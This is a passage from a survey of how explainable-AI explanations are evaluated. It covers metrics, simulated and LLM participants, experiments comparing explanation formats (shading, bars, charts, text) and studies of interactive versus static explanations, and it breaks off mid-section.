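Counterfactual compactness measures how much of the input has to change, either as a distance or as a number of features. Each of the applicant's three routes to approval changes one feature, whether she reads about it in a letter or finds it with a slider, so compactness measures the explanation's content rather than its presentation. Using it to predict how well an explanation serves a reader requires assuming that small changes are easier to understand or carry out.

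Redundancy is the overlap between parts of an explanation, such as two rules that cover the same applicants. Measuring it can reveal padding, but overlap is not necessarily a fault. For example, a bar chart with figures printed at the ends of the bars shows each contribution twice, which may make it easier to use.

Both papers on confidence accuracy tested whether the uncertainty in an explanation was justified. Schwab and Karlen's method attaches an uncertainty estimate to each importance score. They masked features in new samples, measured how much the output changed, and correlated these changes with the estimates, using random estimates as a baseline. For time series, Ghalwash and colleagues compared uncertainty thresholds with the classifier's accuracy.

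If the lender wrote "debt: −2, give or take 0.5", a test of this kind could show whether the 0.5 was justified. It would give the same result if the chart showed the 0.5 as an error bar. The test also assumes that the reader can use the information. Some researchers whose work Nauta and colleagues reviewed dispute this, because people are poor at estimating probabilities.

### Feedback as a measure of interactivity

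The two papers that quantified interactivity, by Chen and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues, measured the accuracy of text explanations after repeated user feedback. Users' corrections go into the method, and the researchers score the text it produces but do not test what the users have learned.

Chen and colleagues also defined a concept-level feedback satisfaction ratio. It measures whether a revised explanation contains the concepts a user wants and leaves out those the user has rejected. Suppose the applicant asks to read about her debt and her job but not her age, and the new text mentions her debt and her age. If all requests count equally, the text meets one of the three. A program can calculate the ratio from a stored list of interests, without anyone giving feedback at the time.

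Both measures can show that feedback has an effect, which is a minimum requirement for an interactive explanation. Both rely on the assumption that users ask for the right things. If the applicant is embarrassed about her debt and asks the lender to leave it out, a text that omits it gets a perfect score on the ratio but hides why the lender refused her. Neither measure covers the slider panel, because she uses it to explore the model and not to correct the explanation.

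Later metrics have not filled this gap, as far as the broadest recent review shows. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed work up to January 2025 and sorted the metrics they found into 41 groups. None of these groups covers format or interactivity, which their criteria leave out. Newer attempts to compute how people respond to a presentation mostly simulate the reader.

### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated users in their 2016 paper on LIME. In one experiment, they labeled some input features untrustworthy and assumed that users would not want the model to rely on them. The simulated user removed these features from the explanation and checked whether the prediction changed.

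For example, the lender in the first section approved the 60-year-old loan applicant with 5 − 3 + 1 + 0 = 3 points. If years employed is the untrustworthy feature, removing its point leaves 2. The lender would refuse the loan at that total, so the simulated user distrusts the approval. If age is the untrustworthy feature, removing it leaves the total at 3, so the simulated user accepts the approval.

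In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues planted misleading correlations in the data and trained pairs of models that did equally well on validation data, although one did worse on the final test. They then tested whether explanations would reveal the better model. Singla and colleagues later tested in a similar way whether their method could uncover biases in data. Such tests show whether an explanation contains the information that a perfectly attentive reader would need for a task. Because the simulated user never misreads a bar or skips a row, a table and a chart with the same numbers again get the same score.

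### Language models as participants

A language model that accepts images might respond differently to a chart and a table, so researchers could in principle use such a model to test explanation formats. Before relying on it, they need to know whether it responds as people do.

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated a human study with seven language models. The original study compared counterfactual and causal explanations in a familiar setting (whether a driver is over the alcohol limit) and an unfamiliar one (whether a chemical is safe). The models rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the system's output for new cases and stated their confidence. The best two, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, matched six of the human study's nine statistical outcomes. All seven did best on prediction and worst on confidence.

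Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) made a broader comparison in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, testing 14 models that accept both text and images on adapted versions of five human studies. For each they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models' results follow the human pattern exactly, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they reverse it.

| Task | What varied | Average correlation (95% interval) |
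|---|---|---|
| Learn a rule from examples, then answer test questions | Counterfactual, causal or no explanation | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.82) |
| Classify people's incomes | Similar examples, highlighted features or no AI advice | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.80) |
| Say how likely one is to see a recommended film | Six types of explanation | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.77) |
| Improve a classifier by changing its training data | Three dashboards | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.64) |
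| Rate plans for reversing a loan refusal | The cost of 200 plans | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) |

The average over all five was 0.65, ranging from 0.88 for GPT-5 mini to 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B. The loan task used a slightly different measure because the original materials were unavailable. Kenny and colleagues checked whether the models, like people, were less willing to follow costlier plans.

Three of the tasks compare only three conditions, so a high correlation is easier to get by chance than it may seem. Three conditions can be ranked in six ways. Barring ties, the correlation is 1 for the human order, 0.5 for the two orders that swap adjacent conditions, and negative for the other three, so a random order would correlate positively half the time. In the learning task, eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, compared with the two or three expected by chance. That is encouraging,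 but models with similar training data do not provide independent evidence.

Kenny and colleagues also worked out when a model can give the wrong scores but the right order. Let μ_i be the average human result with explanation *i*, and ε_i the model's error for that explanation. The model is certain to rank *i* and *j* correctly if

|ε_i − ε_j| < |μ_i − μ_j|

In the human version of the learning task, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations and 61.4% with causal ones, a gap of 2.2 points. If a model scored 20 points higher than people with both types, accuracy would still be higher with counterfactual explanations. But if it scored 23 points higher than people with causal explanations and 20 points higher with counterfactual ones, the order would reverse, with 84.4% for causal and 83.6% for counterfactual.

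This condition is a problem for tests of format. Two displays with the same content may well produce only a small difference between groups of people, which a model's errors can easily reverse. Kenny and colleagues advise using their approach for explanations that differ in structure and have large effects on people. They also converted feature attributions into text and numbers for the models, so their results don't show whether bars work better than tables.

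The dashboard task came closest to testing interactivity, since the models made five attempts and received the results of earlier ones. Twelve of the 14 models had positive correlations, but only five had intervals entirely above zero. A later analysis found that models had trouble using the feedback.

Collecting more simulated responses makes a model's results more consistent but not necessarily closer to human results, because a model can reliably repeat the same wrong ranking. With 100 simulated responses, the models recovered on average 93.4% of the comparisons in their own full results, and with 300 they recovered 96.7%.

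*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) cites evidence that simulated answers vary with the model, its assigned persona, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the response format. A model might therefore predict the lender's decisions better from a table than from a paragraph because of some detail of the prompt that would not affect people. Researchers can reduce this risk by averaging over several wordings and models.

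Researchers who replace users with a language model also have to decide how to present an explanation to the model. *ConSim* (2025) used language models in place of users to test concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier's reasons as higher-level ideas. To keep the prompts simple, the researchers left out minor concepts and turned importance scores into four levels. These choices about size and format might suit people less well. The researchers regard the results as an approximation that can motivate later studies with people.

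*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret such a test. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 predicted which of four size ranges an output fell into. They were right 35.8% of the time without an explanation, 41.7% with feature attributions and a set of metrics, and 39.2% when a written narrative was added to these. The differences could be due to chance (p = 0.41), although average stated confidence rose from 3.33 without an explanation to 3.92 with all three elements. The correct answer was "medium" in 29 of the 60 cases, so always choosing it would have scored 48%, more than the two models averaged in any condition. I would not use models that do worse than a constant guess to judge whether a narrative helps.

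A language model can also rate explanations directly. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had one rate five explanation methods from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity and perceived simplicity. The prompt assigned it the role of a machine-learning developer, data scientist, manager or end user. Some explanations were text only and others combined text with a plot, so the ratings can differ by format. The researchers argue that ordinary metrics don't measure how people respond to format.

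The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 with human ratings, but that comparison used text-only explanations, so it does not show that the judge rates plots as people do. One of the eight qualities is faithfulness, but the judge is given only a description of the model and its prediction and cannot rerun the model, so its faithfulness rating is closer to a rating of plausibility.

Some researchers train the judge on people's ratings instead of relying on a prompt. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) fine-tuned several language models on human ratings of counterfactual explanations and tested them on held-out ratings. Such a judge would have direct evidence only about the formats its raters saw. Outside explanation research, *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested GPT-4o against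 30 people and found that bias and a lack of depth kept the model from simulating them accurately.

### Models of how people read

A cognitive model simulates a reader using explicit assumptions about memory and attention. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) began by asking 20 undergraduates to think aloud while they predicted an AI's output from five attributes. Some saw importance bars, which showed only support for the prediction, and some saw attribution bars, which also showed what counted against it. Students used three strategies with importance bars, but with attribution bars they all added up the evidence on each side, often looking only at the longest bars.

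The researchers turned these strategies into a program that compares each new case with remembered ones. The weight of a remembered case is

S = e^(−α*d* + A), with A = −λ ln Δ*t*

where *d* is its distance from the new case, α is how quickly similarity falls with distance, Δ*t* is the time since the reader saw it, and λ is the rate of forgetting. If λ is 0.5, a case seen four steps ago has half the weight of an equally similar one seen one step ago. The program also forgets cases whose activation A falls below a threshold. In a larger study, it fitted people's decisions better than standard machine-learning models did.

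Because each assumption is visible, researchers can ask whether people failed because they forgot something or because they looked at the wrong attributes. However, the strategies came from people reading coloured bars. One student counted the blue bars, which can't be done with the lender's two sentences. Researchers would need to find out how people read those sentences before simulating a reader of them.

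In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan and colleagues built a similar simulated reader for weights and decision trees. It models a decision as noisy evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold, so it produces a response time as well as an answer. Response time could in principle distinguish a table from a chart with the same numbers, whereas a deletion test scores them equally. The researchers would need timings from people using each display to set the model's parameters.

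## Experiments that vary the format of an explanation

A fair test of format shows people the same content in two forms, such as the lender's table and its bar chart, and compares what they learn or do. Experiments on working systems rarely keep the content the same, because designers who turn scores into a paragraph tend to add reasons. The paragraph also takes longer to read than the chart, and a reader who finds it convincing may be no better at spotting the model's mistakes.

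### The same scores as colours and as bars

The experiments in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) come close to changing only the display. They used highlighted text, in which the shade behind each word represents its influence on the model. Fifty crowdworkers each read 150 sentences from English online reviews, shaded in red as if to explain how an AI had judged their sentiment. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

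There was no model. The researchers gave every word a random score, since they wanted to know how people read shading in general, and a real model's scores may look senseless too. Nobody can say which rating is correct for a given shade of red, so they tested whether the ratings depended on things that should make no difference. They fitted a statistical model of the form

perceived importance = f₁(shade) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + effects of the person and the sentence

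where each f is a smooth curve estimated from the data. Perceived importance is a continuous quantity, which estimated thresholds divide into the seven possible ratings. If a factor has no influence, its curve is flat.

Shade had by far the largest effect, so people did use the explanation. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the rise comes from the larger patch of colour behind a longer word. If the lender shaded an application letter this way, "employed" would get a patch twice as wide as "debt" for the same score. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose gradually during the session. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than their shade warranted, which suggests that people confused how much a word affected the model's output with how much it would have mattered to them.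 One participant gave a full stop a 3, despite its red shading, because they could not see why it would be important.

A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and time into the session. In the third study, which compared displays, 60 new participants saw real attribution scores for a sentiment model. They saw 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with bars and 50 with shading adjusted to cancel the expected errors. With bars, the effect of word length disappeared. Every word gets the same space for its bar, regardless of its length, and the bars have a fixed top and bottom.

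Bars left most of the other distortions in place. People still judged a word partly by how its score ranked within the sentence, although the researchers had expected bars to prevent this. The adjusted shading removed the drift over the session but introduced a distortion that depended on word length. The better display therefore depends on which error matters most.

Since the bars and the ordinary shading show the same scores, these results are good evidence that format changes what people take from an explanation. They are weaker evidence about whether the difference matters in use, because participants rated single words and did not have to predict the model's output or make a decision with its help.

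### Separating the method from the display

Comparisons of explanation methods usually present each method in its own customary format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tried to separate the effects of content and format in healthcare, with members of the public acting as patients and medical students as practitioners. It used two methods, SHAP and Occlusion-1. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. It calculates each feature's share by averaging the effect of adding that feature to every possible combination of the others. Occlusion-1, like the deletion check, measures how the prediction changes when each feature is removed.

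The two can differ even for the lender's simple model. Occlusion-1 gives the applicant's income +3. If the average applicant earns £40,000, which is worth 4 points, SHAP gives her income 3 − 4 = −1. Both values are correct but measure different things, and in a bar chart the two income bars would point in opposite directions.

Participants saw a SHAP chart, an Occlusion-1 chart or an Occlusion-1 text. The two charts differ in content, and the two Occlusion-1 versions differ in format. Overall, people reported better comprehension of Occlusion-1 and more trust in it. When the researchers controlled for format, only the text version scored higher than the SHAP chart, which suggests that the apparent advantage of the method came from a preference for text. A study that compared only the SHAP chart with the Occlusion-1 text could have mistaken this preference for an advantage of the method. However,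 the study did not include a SHAP text, so text may help more with one kind of content than with the other.

Equal content is easiest to secure for rules. The second lender described earlier could publish its rules as a decision table:

| Income | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| £40,000 or more | any | approve |
| under £40,000 | under £5,000 | approve |
| under £40,000 | £5,000 or more | refuse |

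A decision table can express the same logic as a tree or a set of written rules. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, had people solve problems with decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules. Decision tables did significantly better on accuracy, response time and confidence, and participants voted them the easiest to use. An oblique rule tests a weighted sum, for example whether income minus twice the debt exceeds £20,000. The other three formats can generally only approximate such a rule, so comparisons with oblique rules vary content as well as format.

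Because the researchers could mark answers to these tasks as right or wrong, the result is more informative than a preference. It applies to models small enough to print in full.

### Highlighting, charts and text in one decision task

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) compared three explanation formats for decision support, where people already have the facts and an opinion when they see the explanation. They analysed the decisions of 283 people recruited online, who each predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Participants saw each student's grades, credits, family background, tuition payments and debts, and made a first choice. They then saw the AI's suggestion, which was right for 11 of the 15 students, and made a final choice. They got no feedback during the task.

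One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw how much each feature had counted for or against graduation, shown as red and green highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart, or as text. The table gives the estimated effects relative to no explanation, with 95% intervals.

| Explanation | People | Time on final choice | Odds of switching to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 1 | 1 |
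| Highlighting | 74 | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.6) | 1.5 (0.6 to 3.4) |
| Bar chart | 63 | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.9) | 4.9 (1.2 to 20.7) |
| Text | 74 | 4.0 (2.7 to 5.9) | 6.5 (2.0 to 21.7) |

The last column covers only cases in which the AI disagreed with the person's first choice. Across all four groups, people switched in 42.9% of these cases.

Spillner and colleagues write that people were 4.9 times as likely to switch with a chart and 6.5 times as likely with a text. These figures are odds ratios from a logistic regression, where the odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). In the model's reference case, a person without AI experience who sees no explanation has odds of 0.574, or a probability of 0.574/1.574 = 36%. With a chart, the odds become 0.574 × 4.94 = 2.83, a probability of 74%, and with a text they become 3.75, or 79%, so the probability of switching roughly doubles with either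 format.

Even that is uncertain, because if the baseline stays at 36%, the interval for the chart runs from 40% to 92% and the one for the text from 53% to 93%. The published interval for the baseline odds does not contain the published estimate, so at least one of those figures is wrong and the probabilities here only illustrate the scale. The results also don't justify ranking the text above the chart, because the two formats' intervals overlap almost entirely.

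### Was the content the same?

According to Spillner and colleagues, the three formats contained the same information. However, they collected the data in two rounds and changed more than the format between rounds.

The groups with no explanation and with highlighting took part in the first round, which used a simulated AI. The researchers fixed its suggestions in advance, then derived each feature's importance from how well the feature fitted the suggestion. For the second round, which added the chart and the text, they trained a real regression model, deliberately weakened it to match the simulated AI's accuracy, and calculated the importances with SHAP. Both AIs were right 11 times out of 15, but they could have been wrong about different students and given different reasons. Only the second round had an attention question in the final questionnaire, and the researchers excluded the 8.7%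 of people who failed it.

The increase from 1.5 for highlighting to 4.9 for the chart could therefore be due to the format, the new AI, the new importances or the more careful selection of participants. Comparisons between the no-explanation condition and either the chart or the text have the same problem. Randomly assigning participants among all four conditions, with the same AI in each, would have avoided it.

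The chart and the text came from the same round and started from the same kind of SHAP values, but ChatGPT wrote the text and added reasons that the values don't contain. A SHAP value measures only how much a feature moved the prediction. In the published example, the AI predicts that a student will graduate, and the unemployment rate when he enrolled counts in his favour. The text suggests that a stable economy may have helped him find part-time work or an internship. His sex counts slightly against him, which the text attributes to societal and behavioural factors.

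Readers also could not recover the scores from the text, which describes some factors only as "minor" where a chart would show each score as the length of a bar. If text persuaded people more, the invented reasons, rather than the format, could be the cause. Researchers could test this by adding two conditions, one with sentences that only state the scores and one with the same invented reasons printed beside the bars.

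### How much of it did people read?

In the second round, Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of those who had passed the ordinary attention question, 87% did not follow the instruction.

Most people probably did not study that explanation closely. Some may also have noticed the instruction and ignored it, since following it meant giving an answer they knew to be wrong. The researchers had placed the instruction in the easiest of the 15 tasks, where every participant's first choice was correct and the AI agreed. People spent only about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them, so the check tested their attention when they had least reason to read. It doesn't measure how closely they read when the AI disagreed, which are the cases in the analysis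 of switching.

People who failed the check were not necessarily careless about the task either. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, against 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on students who were harder to judge. With the AI's help, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so people could have made this gain by following its suggestions more often, without reading any explanation.

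Reading times support the same conclusion. The published example text has about 270 words, which would take over a minute to read at 240 words a minute. The model's estimate for the reference case is about 4 seconds with no explanation, and so about 16 seconds with a text, which suggests that most readers probably skimmed. They may have picked up a few useful phrases, or the sight of a long, fluent justification may have been enough. Spillner and colleagues ask the same question about their own data but cannot answer it.

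Time is a poor measure of attention when formats differ in length. In ten seconds, a person may see every bar of a chart but read only about 40 words of text. Adjusting for time statistically does not solve this problem. The model of switching includes the time spent on the final choice as a predictor, so it compares people who took equally long, even though the same amount of time allows a nearly complete reading of one format and only a glance at the other. Part of a format's effect may also come from the time it takes to read, and the adjustment would remove that part. Eye tracking could show which parts of an explanation people look at, but participants would know they were being watched and might read more carefully than usual.

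### Adding words to a chart

Designers often keep the chart and put text beside it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this with 128 people recruited online. Each person saw seven visualisations, including a LIME chart, SHAP plots and a heatmap of a circuit board, once without text and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. Some saw all seven without text first, and others saw all seven with text first. After each visualisation, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction.

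| Rating | Without text | With text | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.469 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.387 |

The standardised effect is the average change per person divided by the standard deviation of those changes. An average gain of 0.35 and an effect of 0.469 imply a standard deviation of about 0.75 points, so the changes varied a good deal from person to person. If they followed a bell curve, roughly a third of the participants would have rated their understanding no higher with the text.

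The average gain in perceived understanding looks solid. It appeared for all seven visualisations and was similar among the 75 people who passed every attention and honesty check. An earlier study of 63 people, which used text by GPT-4o, found gains of 0.43 and 0.30 points. The effect of format is less clear, because the text also added new information. The prompt required the text to cover the purpose of the AI, instructions for reading the picture, an interpretation of the case, an analogy, the practical implication and any relevant accuracy improvements. People who read the explanation of the circuit-board heatmap therefore learned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reason to trust the system regardless of how they interpret the picture, and the heatmap had the largest gain in perceived understanding of the seven visualisations.

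People spent only about 5% longer on a page with text, and this difference could be due to chance. The circuit-board explanation alone has about 200 words, so either the text saved people time on the picture or many of them did not read all of it.

Truss and colleagues also report that perceived understanding accounts statistically for almost all of the gain in trust, 0.239 of 0.255 points. Both measures are the same participant's ratings of the same screen. As the researchers acknowledge, fluent text may help people understand or only make them feel that they do, and either would produce this pattern. They measured only perceptions and time on the page, so a participant who misread the charts could still have given the highest ratings.

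Doctors have more at stake in reading such charts correctly. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), an article in *npj Digital Medicine*, measured what clinicians did with an AI's advice as well as how they rated it. The clinicians received the result alone, the result with a SHAP explanation, or the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation, in a counterbalanced order. The measure of acceptance was the weight of advice:

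weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first plans to give 2 units of a drug, hears that the AI advises 6, and settles on 5, the weight of the advice is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the advice did not change the dose, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The average weights by seniority were as follows.

| Clinicians | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
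|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The differences among fellows could be due to chance. Usability ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 60.3 to 68.5 with SHAP and to 72.7 with the interpretation. The clinicians did not find the fuller versions more complex.

This is stronger evidence than a rating of trust, because the clinicians changed their decisions. But the clinical interpretation still added content. It connected the scores to medical knowledge, much as ChatGPT's text connected them to theories about students, and that connection may be what helped. No group received the interpretation without the SHAP explanation, so the study can't show whether the plot contributed anything beyond the interpretation.

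Readers sometimes need only a brief explanation to understand a chart. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study of cardiovascular clinicians, several participants did not understand the axis labels and units of a SHAP plot until someone briefly explained them. Most then called the plot intuitive, and many liked its bars and colours because they gave a quick overview. An experiment that compares an unexplained chart with a text may therefore measure unfamiliarity with the chart, which brief training could fix. Spillner and colleagues guarded against this by giving the chart's readers an example and instructions beforehand.

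The best chart may also depend on the data. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, clinicians compared three visual designs for explaining predictions that a patient would need a breathing tube. All three showed changes over time, and the clinicians found a SHAP heatmap the most useful. Heatmaps suit hourly measurements because each row can show a measurement's whole history. This preference does not contradict the distortions that Schuff and colleagues found in coloured words, where the size of each patch depended on the word's spelling.

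### Who reads it, and whether it convinces them too easily

Spillner and colleagues counted how often people switched to the AI's answer, separately for when the AI was right and when it was wrong. An explanation that helps people judge the AI should make them switch more often when the AI is right and less often when it is wrong.

| Readers | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Difference |
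|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |
| Text, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |
| Bar chart, AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 points |
| All participants and formats | 48% | 34% | 14 points |

The text was very persuasive to people without AI experience, but it gave them almost no help in judging when the AI was right. Counting only changes of mind would have made it look like the most successful explanation in the experiment. Among people with AI experience, those who read the text did about as well as the average participant, while those who saw the chart were more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

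The differences are descriptive and based on small groups. The AI was wrong about four students, so each participant could contribute at most four cases to the middle column, and only those where their first choice had been correct. The regression gives some support to the contrast between people with and without AI experience. Experience multiplied the text's odds ratio by 0.28 (interval 0.09 to 0.88), which reduces it from 6.5 for people without AI experience to about 1.8 for people with it. The 6.5 should therefore not be applied to readers in general.

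Truss and colleagues found that participants who often used tools for explaining AI gained less understanding and trust from the added text, perhaps because they could already read the charts, while those who often used AI in everyday life gained more trust. However, 59.4% of participants said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which seems high for people recruited online and suggests that some misunderstood the question. Researchers would probably learn more from a short test of chart reading before the experiment than from asking participants how experienced they are.

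The effect of the format also varied by specialism in the clinician study. The weight that emergency doctors gave to the AI's advice rose from 0.43 with the result alone to 0.83 with SHAP and the clinical interpretation. Among surgical staff it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a change that could be due to chance, so an average over all the departments would overstate the effect on them. A more persuasive format helps only when the advice is better than the doctor's own estimate, and does more harm than a less persuasive one when the advice is worse.

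That danger may extend to trained readers. DHInsights (2026), a trade publication on digital health, describes a study from the August 2026 issue of *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin lesions from images. Some saw only an AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation, which in one version was text written by a language model. In some situations, the explanations seemed to do more harm than good because they were too persuasive.

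Researchers can detect this kind of harm by putting deliberate errors in the AI's advice. This doesn't show whether a reader has understood the model, since someone may reject a bad suggestion from knowledge of students or skin lesions alone. The forward simulation test described earlier would measure understanding more directly, but neither Spillner and colleagues nor Truss and colleagues used it. A comparison of the lender's bar chart with its two sentences should include applicants for whom the model's decision differs from the one most people would make, because a format that only made the lender sound reasonable would be of little help with those applicants.

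## Experiments that compare interactive and static explanations

The slider panel lets the applicant choose what to see, while a bar chart or a paragraph shows only what the lender has chosen. The respondents in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), who work with AI, strongly wanted interactive explanations and thought that dialogue in ordinary language could be a good way to provide them.

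Experiments comparing interactive and static explanations have had mixed results. People learned more about an admissions algorithm when they could change its inputs, but similar controls did not improve people's predictions about defendants. People who could chat with an assistant made no better loan decisions than people who had a dashboard. Those with the more interactive version usually received more information or spent longer on the task, so even a clear difference may not be due to interactivity.

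### Choosing, changing and asking

People can interact with an explanation in several ways. The applicant might choose what to see, for example by clicking the debt row of the lender's table to open a note about how the lender counts debt. She might change an input and see how the output changes, as she does with the sliders. Or she might ask a question in her own words, such as "Would it help if I paid off my car?"

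Each form requires different work from the system. A clickable note only shows text the lender wrote in advance, whereas a slider requires running the model again, on figures that may not match any real applicant. To answer a typed question, the system must also work out what the question means, and it may get that wrong. Some systems described in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also let users correct the model, for instance by re-weighting its features, but this is meant to improve the model rather than inform the user.

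*ReasonX* (2026) quotes Sokol and Flach, who reserve the term "truly interactive" for explanations whose content the user can adapt. A button that redraws the lender's table as a chart would not qualify, because the content stays the same.

In *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 studies that tested interactive explanations with people. They classified the techniques by their role in the cognitive process of explaining. The three types in the title correspond roughly to choosing, changing and asking. They found the evidence for benefits unclear and the results on cognitive load and overconfidence conflicting, and they listed learning among the outcomes that researchers had rarely explored.

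### Changing the inputs

The best evidence that interactivity helps people understand a model comes from Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They asked 199 people online to work out how an algorithm made graduate admissions decisions. To build the algorithm, the researchers invented 100 student profiles that matched a public university's published statistics. Two of the researchers sorted the profiles into four classes, from strong reject to strong accept, and the team then trained a linear model to reproduce these decisions from fifteen attributes, such as test scores.

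Each participant used one of four interfaces. The interactive ones, unlike the static ones, let participants change a student's attributes and see the resulting decision. Half of the interfaces were "white-box" and included a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. The others were "black-box" and showed only the attributes and the result. Participants then took a quiz based on the assumption that someone who understands an algorithm can see which attributes cause its decisions and predict what would change them.

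People with interactive interfaces did better on the quiz and rated their own understanding more highly. White-box interfaces improved the quiz results but not the ratings. Interactivity was more effective than the white-box strategy, but it took people longer. People's trust in the algorithm did not depend on the interface or on how well they understood the algorithm.

The sliders may have helped because they provided better information. Readers of the static black-box version could scroll through 20 fixed profiles, five for each decision. If every attribute had only two possible values, there would already be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 profiles to explore. The kind of comparison matters more than the number, though. The model's score has the form

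score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₅x₁₅

where each x is an attribute and each w its weight. Someone who raises x₃ by one and leaves the rest alone changes the score by exactly w₃. Two randomly chosen students probably differ in many attributes at once, so a reader cannot tell which of them changed the decision. Cheng and colleagues could have given the static group the same kind of evidence by printing pairs of students who differed in one attribute. Without such a group, the result shows that people learn from well-chosen comparisons, but not that they have to make the comparisons themselves.

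Knowing how a model works does not guarantee better decisions. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested decisions directly with three prediction tasks. The tasks were to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and what a person's profession was from a short online biography. Each task had 1,296 participants, 216 in each of six groups.

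Participants trained on a few examples and then made 20 predictions. The static help showed the AI's prediction and highlighted important features in colour. The interactive help added a "what-if" copy of the defendant, and participants could use sliders and menus to change its age, prior arrests and other features. For biographies, they could delete words and see how the prediction changed. Some groups had interactive help in both phases, and others only in training.

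Interactive help did not make people significantly more accurate than static help in any of the tasks, nor did it make them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. In both tasks about defendants, though, people were more likely to call the interactive help useful. Such ratings may be a poor measure of the display itself. In the reoffending task, people who trained with the interactive version and then made their predictions with the static one rated the static help as more useful than did people who used the static version throughout.

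The study found no improvement, and its groups were large enough that it probably would have detected a gain of 10 percentage points, though it could have missed one of 2. Suppose people get about 60% of ten cases right and their scores differ only by chance. The standard deviation of a score is then √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or 15.5 percentage points, and the difference between two groups of 216 has a standard error of 15.5 × √(2/216), or about 1.5 points. A 95% interval would extend about 3 points either way, and real differences in ability would probably widen it.

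The interactive groups also had two advantages unrelated to control. They saw a table of the model's weights, which Liu and colleagues hid from the static groups because numbers without interaction might be a burden. They also took longer, typically 12 minutes compared with 7 in the other groups. If extra information and time help at all, they should have favoured interactivity, so these differences could explain a gain more easily than the null result. The numbers could still have confused some people and cancelled out a benefit from the sliders.

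Liu and colleagues suspect that people used the controls to confirm what they already believed. In an exit survey about the tasks involving defendants, participants named the three features that most influenced their predictions. For pretrial release, those who had used interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often than other participants did. They named prior convictions less often, although these were among the three best predictors in the data. For reoffending, they named race and sex more often. This raises concern about bias but does not prove it, because the comparison was exploratory and race had some predictive value in the reoffending data.

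The two studies are compatible because Cheng and colleagues had participants predict the algorithm's decisions, while Liu and colleagues had theirs predict what would happen to defendants. Liu and colleagues' models predicted those outcomes correctly in only about 55% to 68% of cases, so a participant who had learned such a model perfectly could have predicted all its decisions and still misjudged roughly a third or more of the defendants.

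### Asking questions

Mindlin, Robrecht and Cimiano expect dialogue to be better than a dashboard because it is a more intuitive way to request information. They also observe that researchers often evaluate interactive systems by user satisfaction. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared the two kinds of interface by measuring people's decisions as well as their opinions. The 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with the AI's advice.

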